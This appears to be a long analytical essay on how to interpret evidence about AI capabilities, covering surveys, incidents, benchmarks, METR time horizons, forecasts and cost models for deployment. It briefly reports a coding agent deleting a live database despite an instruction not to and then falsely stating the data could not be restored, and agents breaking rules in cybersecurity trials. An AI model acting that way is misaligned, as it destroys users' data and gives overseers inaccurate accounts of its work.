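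Managers have to make a similar estimate when a company survey asks whether AI has affected profits. Suppose the share of firms that make wide use of AI agents doubles in a year, while the share reporting any effect on profit stays the same. Sceptics could fairly take this as a sign that wider use had not yet spread the financial benefit to more firms. But the total benefit could still have grown, because a firm whose gain rose from $1 million to $50 million would count once in both years. Many of the new projects might also be too recent to affect a year's accounts.

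The widely quoted claim that 95% of company AI pilots returned nothing comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a report that MIT's Project NANDA issued in July 2025. *Fortune* publicised it the next month under a headline about pilots failing. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses from senior leaders at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

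According to the report, 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put the tools into successful use. The 95% is everyone else, including the 80% of organisations that had never run a pilot. Of those that had, 5 out of 20 succeeded, which implies a failure rate of 75%.

Success also required users or executives to report a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A pilot that saved some time, was still running or had never been measured would not qualify, so "no measured return" is a better description than "no return". For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the report put successful use at about 40%. Its sample was small and not random, so its percentages are imprecise, but they support the more modest claim that in early 2025 many organisations had trouble getting demonstrable results from specialised AI tools.

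The report attributed much of this to tools that did not remember feedback or fit into existing work. Some of that is a limit of the product, and some comes from how the organisation introduced it. A count of failed pilots includes both, along with projects that failed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as losing their budget.

### Single cases and the missing denominator

Individual incidents get more attention than surveys. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent not to make changes. The agent also generated a message that he could not restore the data, which turned out to be false.

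This one case refutes any claim that such an agent will always obey an instruction to leave data alone. It doesn't show how often agents delete databases, because that would require knowing how many times they had access to one. The damage was possible because the agent could write to the live database during development, and Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. That was a sensible precaution whatever the rate of deletions, because it took little effort and the possible loss was large.

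Court filings with invented citations are a more common failure. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they submitted a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public list of similar cases, which had grown to several hundred by late 2025. The list shows that the problem recurs and that lawyers do not reliably check what a model gives them.

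Calculating an error rate from the list would require knowing how many filings lawyers had prepared with AI. The list is also incomplete, since it includes only invented material that a court or an opponent noticed. Even the trend is hard to interpret. If lawyers used AI for four times as many filings and the share with invented citations fell by half, the number of cases would still double.

*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven families of chatbots. Complaints about wrong or unreliable answers were the most common. Discussion of GPT models was more often about safety and fairness, and discussion of Gemini more often about privacy. Such a collection can reveal problems that laboratory tests overlook, but it cannot rank the products by risk without figures for how much each is used. A chatbot with 500 complaints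 from 100 million conversations has a tenth of the complaint rate of one with 50 complaints from a million. The researchers also collected top-ranking posts, which favours stories that other users found striking.

A success, like a failure, is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts were made. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, used AI to port it from the programming language Zig to Rust. This counts against any claim that AI cannot contribute to large changes in real software. But Bun had advantages that many projects lack. The existing program showed what the new one should do, and a large set of automatic tests could reveal many of the differences. Anthropic, which sells coding models, had bought Bun in December 2025, so the project also had expert help and a strong reason to succeed. The case could give another company a reason to try its own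 port, but to estimate its chance of success, the company would need to know how many similar attempts others had made, including those they abandoned and never announced.

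## What past and present limits say about future progress

Benchmarks and workplace studies describe the systems that people tested, but readers often treat a failure as a prediction about future systems. Enough time has passed to check some of these predictions, and both critics and enthusiasts have made mistakes. Some limits that critics named disappeared within a year or two, while some breakthroughs did not arrive by the dates enthusiasts gave.

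### Old failures cited as current

Bowman, who warned about test sets made from a model's own mistakes, devotes much of *The Dangers of Underclaiming* to researchers who cite the failures of old systems as though current ones shared them. One example is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They took SQuAD, a test in which a system answers questions about a short passage, and added a sentence to each passage that looked relevant but did not change the answer. People saw through the trick, but many of the best systems did not. Later models did better, as these scores show (100 would mean that every answer matched the correct one):

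| Model | Year | Original test | Worst of several distracting sentences | One distracting sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the hardest version, the gap to a perfect score shrank from 61 points to 31 in two years. Yet Bowman found an award-winning 2020 paper that used the 2017 result to support a claim about "current deep learning systems". The distracting sentences still lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet, so a careful writer in 2020 could have cited the newer figures and still made a critical point.

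Bowman also measured the delay between a model's release and the research on its weaknesses. He took ten papers at random from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in autumn 2018. The median lag was nearly three years. A similar check of a conference later that year found a lag of two years. Good analysis takes time, and researchers often choose older models to reproduce earlier findings. But readers then see the successes of new systems beside the weaknesses of old ones, and may conclude that the successes are an illusion.

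Bowman gives two reasons why this matters. The first is that researchers can lose credibility. Suppose a company screens job applicants with a model that is biased against some of them. If researchers tell the company that the model does not understand language, and the company can see that it works well enough, the company has little reason to believe them about the bias either. The second reason is that governments and researchers will not prepare for the effects of much stronger systems if they think there has been no real progress so far.

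Both arguments are plausible, but he does not document a company that ignored a warning for this reason, and his samples are too small to show how common underclaiming is. He also accepts that hype is a serious problem and cites a prominent 2018 claim that machine translation had matched human translators.

As a remedy, he proposes that writers who report a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current systems, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a model like it. He does not propose the same rule for successes, because developers try to reproduce successes and remove failures in their next model.

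### How some named limits fared

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense built from pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a reader knows that "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. Researchers hoped that a system would need knowledge of the physical world to choose correctly. Bowman reports that BERT did slightly worse than chance on one version of the test, while DeBERTa, a similar model from 2020, scored 96%. The result refuted the claim that such models could not resolve these pronouns, but it did not show that DeBERTa had common sense in general, because a model can learn to answer one kind of question without being able to use the same knowledge elsewhere.

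Gary Marcus published lists of mistakes by GPT-2 and GPT-3. In one example, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, and GPT-2 completed the passage by putting the number of frogs at seventeen. Scott Alexander points out in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* that later versions soon fixed most of the listed flaws. Marcus accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away.

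The examples were failures of particular models, and Alexander was right to expect improvement. But a developer can fix published examples without fixing the weakness that caused them, so Marcus could reasonably ask for new ones. Marcus's claim that there is an underlying problem is harder to test, because any later mistake can count as evidence for it, but no number of correct answers clearly counts against it.

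Benchmarks give a better record, since a new model faces questions of the same kind as an old one. On three that their makers designed to be hard for AI, scores rose quickly:

| Benchmark | Best score around launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, puzzles with coloured grids | Low single digits, March 2025 | 77.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
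| FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The ARC-AGI-3 row uses scores from ARC Prize's Standard harness, not the 99.9% that appears in the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

The mathematics scores come from two versions of the test. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, issued a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, and Tier 4 went from 50 problems to 43. The errors could have caused some correct answers to be marked wrong in 2025, but not many. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty and the marking rejected every correct answer to them, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved only about 9% of the sound problems, far below 97.6%.

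Anyone who took the launch scores as evidence of a lasting limit was therefore proved wrong within six to fourteen months. A score near zero is weak evidence of how far away success is. If a task needs 30 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish it about once in 800 attempts. Improving to 90% per step raises the completion rate only to 4%, but improving to 99% raises it to 74%.

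These benchmarks are not a random sample of limits, however. Their makers looked for tasks that current models failed, so the first scores were bound to be low. Developers then worked to raise the scores because high scores bring publicity. The speed at which these scores rise may therefore overstate how quickly models overcome limits that get less attention.

### Predictions that came too early

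In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors and carry out procedures. Hinton inferred too much from one skill that models were gaining, and critics make a similar mistake when they infer too much from one that models lack.

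Elon Musk has given several dates for AI that surpasses people. In 2020 he said that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In 2022 he said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet against him in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024 he expected AI smarter than the smartest human within about two years. The first date has passed, and the models of mid-2025 still failed on an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi.

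Sceptics such as Marcus also correctly predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint people. His *GPT-5 overdue, overhyped and underwhelming* describes some who had sincerely expected the model to be AGI when OpenAI released it in August 2025. But a release can disappoint people even when progress has not slowed. By one METR measure, GPT-5 could handle tasks more than three times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could six months earlier.

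Some claims of success are too vague to be wrong. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had declared its arrival twice before. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but his September post did not mention that test. R&D World reports that even in March he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious about timing, saying that people may look back in a couple of years and date the creation of AGI to about this time (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

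### Weaknesses that have lasted

Two weaknesses have persisted through every generation of language models so far. Models confidently state invented facts, and lawyers were still filing briefs with made-up citations years after the first fines for doing so. Models are also unevenly reliable, and can do something very difficult and then fail at something that looks easy.

The economist Basil Halperin gave Roytburg a small example. He asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It finished the job, but he had to supervise it for three hours. A larger test, GDPx, appeared in November 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis built it from long tasks in eleven fields, and an agent may have to search thousands of files for what it needs. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, says that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest,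 at 12%, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law. In 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, the agents broke at least one of their rules.

GDPx is weaker evidence about the future than about the present, partly because scores on new benchmarks usually start low. SemiAnalysis says that safety filters lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra ranks first when the three fields with active filters are excluded. Every model scored zero in law, which could come from a shared weakness or from a marking rule that few human lawyers would satisfy.

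Weaknesses on tasks whose results are hard to check can be expected to last longer than others. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when software can check the result, as it can with a sum, a proof or a program. It is harder to apply when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research topic. Developers therefore remove limits on easily checked tasks first. Most of the famous limits that were overcome quickly involved such tasks, because benchmark makers also prefer tasks that are easy to mark.

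The pattern is only a tendency, because progress can also be fast on work without an automatic check, even if performance is still low. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects that human judges mark, rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in nine months.

### How METR measures time horizons

The most widely used basis for forecasts is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, and has nothing to do with how long the model runs. METR obtains it in four steps:

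1. People with the relevant skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take.
2. A model attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the length of a task, the curve has the form

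success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon has grown as follows:

| Model | Date of release or test | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
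| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures for the first four models are from January 2026, before METR corrected a modelling problem that had raised recent values by up to 20%. In that January table, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 89 days since 2024. Several groups later estimated the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the horizon would double nine times during the three-year lag that Bowman found, a 512-fold increase in task length.

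### Success half the time and success most of the time

A model that succeeds half the time is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which half. METR therefore also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. When it first tested Claude Opus 4.5, it estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The curve through those two points gives these lengths:

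| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | About 7 minutes |
| 99% | About 7 seconds |

The figures in the last row are not reliable as exact values, because METR chose its tasks to locate the middle of the curve, and a few faulty tasks that no model can pass would flatten the curve and lower the figures for high success rates. The table still shows how a model can have a long headline horizon and often fail at short tasks.

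The gap also implies a delay. The 50% horizon here is almost eleven times the 80% horizon, or about 3.4 doublings. If both horizons double every four months, models will reach any given task length at 80% success about fourteen months after they reach it at 50%. If the 80% horizon grows more slowly, the delay will lengthen.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI to argue that this is happening in real work. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete for OpenAI's researchers with 80% success grew much more slowly than an extension of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks selecting clear-cut tasks and leaving out the messiness of ordinary work.

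His criticism is a strong argument against reading a time horizon as the length of job that a company can hand over, but it is less conclusive about the rate of progress. Four months is a short period, and staff may give an agent harder or vaguer tasks as it improves, so its success rate on tasks of a given length could stay level even as it became more capable. To separate changes in the agent from changes in the tasks, OpenAI would need to run its older and newer models on the same sample of internal tasks.

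### When models outgrow the test

To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the model passes about half the time. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data no longer determine where the curve crosses 50%, and small changes in method can change the estimate a lot. In May 2026, METR called any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. This is why the entry for Claude Mythos Preview is a lower bound.

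Longer tasks are expensive to make and to time. To have five experts each do twenty month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for more than eight years of work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's updated measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the new tasks are estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. Errors in estimated human times have a larger effect on a time horizon that relies more on those estimates.

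The exponential trend continued on the new tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did badly on them. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these more open-ended tests and found the results unsurprising. The results support the view that progress is slower on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, though one round of results cannot show how quickly the gap will close.

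Extrapolations of the horizon depend heavily on the doubling time. A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times a working week of 40, which is about 5.6 doublings. If the horizon was one week in September 2026, it will reach a year in about May 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months, or around the end of 2029 if it doubles every seven. These dates are not forecasts of when AI could replace an employee for a year, because the measure covers only tasks that resemble METR's.

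### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Any exponential trend ends eventually, so people who expect a slowdown need a reason to think it will come soon. Marcus argues that scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve with more data and computing, are "empirical observations, like Moore's Law", and that Moore's Law ran out. In the October 2025 talk that R&D World describes, he pointed to GPT-5 and to Meta's disappointing Llama 4 as signs that the pattern was already fading. He also cited Richard Sutton, whom supporters of scaling had admired for his essay "The Bitter Lesson", and who has since praised Marcus's work on the limits of language models.

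In the year after the talk, the evidence went against the prediction that progress would fade. Time horizons kept growing, and scores on three hard benchmarks either nearly reached the maximum or moved much closer to it. The narrower claim, that adding computing power is not enough by itself, has held up better, since reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and better harnesses all contributed to the recent gains.

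The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that further gains from scaling up reinforcement learning should require much larger increases in total computing than earlier gains did. When developers began to apply reinforcement learning at scale, it used a small part of their computing budget, so they could increase it tenfold without adding much to the total. A tenfold increase raises the total by 9% if reinforcement learning takes 1% of the training budget, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it takes half. In 2026 Ord wrote that he expected "appreciable slowing" from 2027. His argument has the advantage of explaining both why the trend has been so fast and why it might stop. It would fail if developers found ways to get the same improvement from less computing.

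Yann LeCun still holds that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, because they lack a world model. He could be right even if current trends continue for years, since a system could do very well on METR's tasks without leading to anything more general. His forecast is therefore of little use for predicting what next year's models will be able to do.

### Reasons to expect continued speed

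The AI Futures Project, the group behind a 2025 scenario called *AI 2027*, expects progress to speed up because AI systems will do more of the research that improves AI. One version of its forecast assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from four months, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. Ten of them take about 26 months, compared with 40 if the pace stays constant. The whole infinite series adds up to only

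4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

at which point the formula gives an infinite horizon. Nothing real can do that, so the assumption must break down somewhere, and the forecast depends heavily on where. The move in METR's estimates from about four months to 3.6 happens to match one step of the series. It is far too small to count as evidence, especially since METR changed its tasks between the two estimates.

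Better evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which gave METR's staff access to internal data for more than two months. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with much uncertainty. By that estimate, without AI's help Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

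METR also collected people's own estimates of how much AI sped up their work, which programmers had gotten wrong in its first trial. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up the company by the same amount.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the removed evidence often had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. It also warned that the index behind the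 twofold figure covers easily checked tasks, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Mowshowitz considers this pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, while Naam finds that the same scenario greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. Both can be right, since Mowshowitz is comparing how fast AI is improving on checkable tasks and Naam is comparing the length of task that AI completes in practice.

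### What panels and markets expect

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. In the spring of 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

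These dates look very late compared with claims that AGI has already arrived, largely because of how the institute defines AGI. Its AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that did this in every field but law would not qualify.

The panel's record gives some reason to expect earlier dates. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Models reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. But forecasters can underestimate test scores and still be right that high scores will take a long time to change most jobs.

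Interest rates offer another kind of forecast. Halperin, who has studied what financial markets imply about AI, told Roytburg that each extra percentage point of economic growth should raise real interest rates by roughly one point. If investors expected AI to add ten points of growth, long-term rates would be far higher than they are. He also cited research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields have tended to fall slightly around major model releases, as though the models had disappointed investors. But rates depend on many other things, and investors may be no better than the experts at predicting a technology that has surprised them before.

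### Ten tasks for the end of 2027

Forecasts are easiest to judge when both sides agree beforehand on what would prove them wrong. Marcus and Brundage published such a test in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, expects rapid progress. If AI systems can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses.

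Several terms prevent disputes that have spoiled other predictions. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the outcome. Each task must be feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a system can count even if nobody had a commercial reason to build it. Developers may adapt a system to a task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Both men agreed in advance that success at eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

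Brundage's stake implies great confidence. He would lose ten times as much as Marcus would, so he breaks even on average only if his chance of winning is about 91%. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to be completed, each would need about an 89% chance of completion for him to reach that figure. At 80% each, his chance of winning would be only 68%. Forecasters were less optimistic. A January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows them giving Marcus an 83% chance of winning.

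The judges have not ruled on any task, but some recent evidence bears on the result. For example, Mowshowitz's *AI #196* of 26 November 2026 reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that the proof exists in Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

| Task, in brief | Evidence by late November 2026 |
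|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes | No ruling |
| 2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the text | No ruling, though Metaculus forecasters gave this a 99% chance by 2030 |
| 3. Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Models still invent facts |
| 4. Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | GPT-6 Astra beat most people on ARC-AGI-3, but its games are simple puzzles |
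| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Every model scored zero on law in GDPx |
| 6. Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or for a non-expert | AI ported Bun to another language, but with experts and an existing program to copy |
| 7. Write Pulitzer-quality books with little or no human help | Mowshowitz calls AI writing remarkably bad |
| 8. Write Oscar-quality screenplays on the same terms | As for books |
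| 9. Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries on the same terms | The reported Riemann proof, if it holds up, though a mathematician took part |
| 10. Turn published mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | The same proof is in Lean, but the test is 20 papers out of 20 from different areas |

Brundage can lose only two tasks and still win. Books and screenplays both depend on literary quality, so one lasting weakness could lose him both. He would then need every other task, including the two that forbid invented facts.

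Accounts of the current score differ. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on 3 September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. Three days later he estimated that Astra might meet one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* restated this estimate as a definite claim that it does. Newer models have since appeared, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz's *AI #195* describes.

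The list has weaknesses as a definition of AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several tasks look more like superintelligence, and accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts from another definition he had helped to develop. The first objection is fair, because Marcus and Brundage themselves expect ordinary adults to manage only four of the tasks, and four others are at the limit of what the most gifted people can do. The second is weaker, because the list dates from 2024 and its deadline has not changed. The list also uses phrases such as "Oscar-caliber", which leave the judges a lot of discretion.

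We can learn more from a larger set of predictions with stated probabilities than from a single bet. *Hurtling through 2026* revisits ten predictions that a forecaster made in five areas, including mathematics and game design. In each area, the forecaster gave AI about an 80% chance of doing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing a harder one. If those probabilities were right, about five of the ten predictions should come true. Eight or nine would mean that the forecaster had underestimated progress, and one or two would mean the opposite. One result in mathematics that had looked clear turned out to be ambiguous, which complicated the scoring.

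### Whether GPT-6 Astra vindicates Marcus

The two sides can claim the same result, as Marcus's response to GPT-6 Astra shows. While Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games, it wrote compact symbolic notes on how each one worked, such as where a mechanism was and which control moved it. Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, and he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build them. But he did not accept the score as proof of AGI. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects Astra to do best where software can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended tasks.

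Marcus's critics can reply that he predicted something else. He argued that scaling would not solve the core problems of neural networks, and recommended combining them with other methods. If Astra learned to write symbolic models through ordinary training, he was right that such models are useful but wrong to doubt that a language model could learn to make them. If OpenAI built special symbolic machinery into Astra, his recommendation looks much better. Marcus himself complains that OpenAI has disclosed too little about how Astra works, so nobody outside the company can yet tell which is true.

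His record is mixed in the same way. He was right about GPT-5's reception and about the persistence of invented facts, but most of the specific mistakes on his early lists disappeared within a few years. His predictions that a weakness would continue in some form held up better than the particular failures he offered as evidence of it. Researchers can test his prediction about Astra's robustness by giving it games whose rules change partway through and checking whether it corrects its notes.

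## Deciding whether a limited system is good enough to use

A forecast for 2028 is of little use to a manager who has to choose software this month. The choice depends on how a system compares with whoever does the work now, since people make mistakes too, and on what happens when the system is wrong. Critics often argue only that a system makes mistakes, and supporters only that it is usually right, but both can be true of the same system. A system that is right 99% of the time is a bad choice if the other 1% is ruinous. One that is right 60% of the time may be worth using if people can reject a bad answer at a glance.

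### The expected cost of a task

A firm can compare its options by estimating the average cost of a task under each, including the losses from mistakes. All the values in this example are invented:

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| AI's success rate | 1 − *e* | 90%, so *e* is 10% |
| Cost of one run | *a* | $1 |
| Cost of checking an output | *c* | $6 |
| Share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch | *d* | 95% |
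| Cost of redoing a rejected output | *r* | $40 |
| Loss from an error that nobody catches | *L* | $500 or $50,000 |
| Cost of having a person do the task | *h* | $40 |
| Person's error rate | *q* | Zero, to begin with |

The expected cost of using the AI with a reviewer is

*a* + *c* + *e* × *d* × *r* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*

Running the AI and checking its work costs $7 per task. Reviewers reject 9.5% of outputs, and redoing them adds an average of $3.80 per task. Another 0.5% of outputs are wrong but pass review. If each of these errors causes a $500 loss, they add an average of $2.50, for a total of $13.30 per task, about a third of the $40 a person costs. If each causes a $50,000 loss, they add $250, and the total is $260.80. If *L* is the loss from each missed error, the two options cost the same when 10.80 + 0.005 × *L* = 40, which gives *L* = $5,840.

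The same AI, with the same success rate, is therefore a bargain for one firm and a serious mistake for another. The result also depends heavily on the reviewers:

| Option | Cost if a missed error loses $500 | Cost if it loses $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person who makes no errors | $40 | $40 |
| AI, reviewers catch 95% of errors | $13.30 | $260.80 |
| AI, reviewers catch half | $34 | $2,509 |
| AI, no review | $51 | $5,001 |

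If a missed error costs less than about $103, the cheapest option is to use the AI's work without review. Reviewers may also reject correct work. If they rejected 5% of the correct outputs, redoing those would add $1.80 per task.

### When the person also makes mistakes

If the person gets 1% of tasks wrong, including the ones redone after the AI fails, and nobody checks the person's work, the person costs $40 plus 1% of the loss from an error. The AI with a reviewer costs $10.80 plus about 0.6% of that loss. The AI with a reviewer is now cheaper however large the loss is, even though the AI makes ten times as many errors as the person before review.

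This comparison is unfair to the person, because only the AI has a reviewer. If the same reviewers also check the person's work, the costs are:

| Option | Cost if a missed error loses $500 | Cost if it loses $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Person, no review | $45 | $540 |
| Person with review | $46.68 | $76.13 |
| AI with review | $13.78 | $308.30 |

The AI is then cheaper for losses up to about $6,640, and the reviewed person is cheaper above that. Claims that an AI system beats current practice can leave out the third option of improving current practice.

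A firm can get some of these numbers from its accounts but has to measure others. METR's first trial with programmers is a reason not to rely on staff's own estimates of the time AI saves.

### How an agent fails, as well as how often

An average cost says nothing about the pattern of errors. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a way to describe that pattern. Their group at Princeton University, which includes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering. They divide reliability into four parts:

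| Part | Question | How the group measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, each time? | Run each task five times |
| Robustness | Does it cope with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools? | Divide its accuracy after the change by its accuracy before |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is likely to fail? | Ask how confident it is after each task and compare the answer with the result |
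| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how much harm could follow? | Have another model judge the record of each task |

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and the tracker used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. It found that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model releases, but the overall reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

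That result comes partly from how the group defines its scores. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its outcome consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. An agent that always succeeds or always fails therefore scores 1. If a new model succeeds in four runs out of five at something its predecessor could never do, its consistency falls from 1 to 0.36, though most users would prefer the new model. Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy on purpose, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how easy they are to manage. An agent that always succeeds on the same six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four scores 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. Still, a buyer can't conclude from a flat reliability score that there has been no useful progress.

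The group used one harness per benchmark, and several stronger models have appeared since. The finding that harmless rewording still affects models is easier to interpret, because it compares each model with itself. Most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse with paraphrased instructions. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task.

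### Severity and predictability

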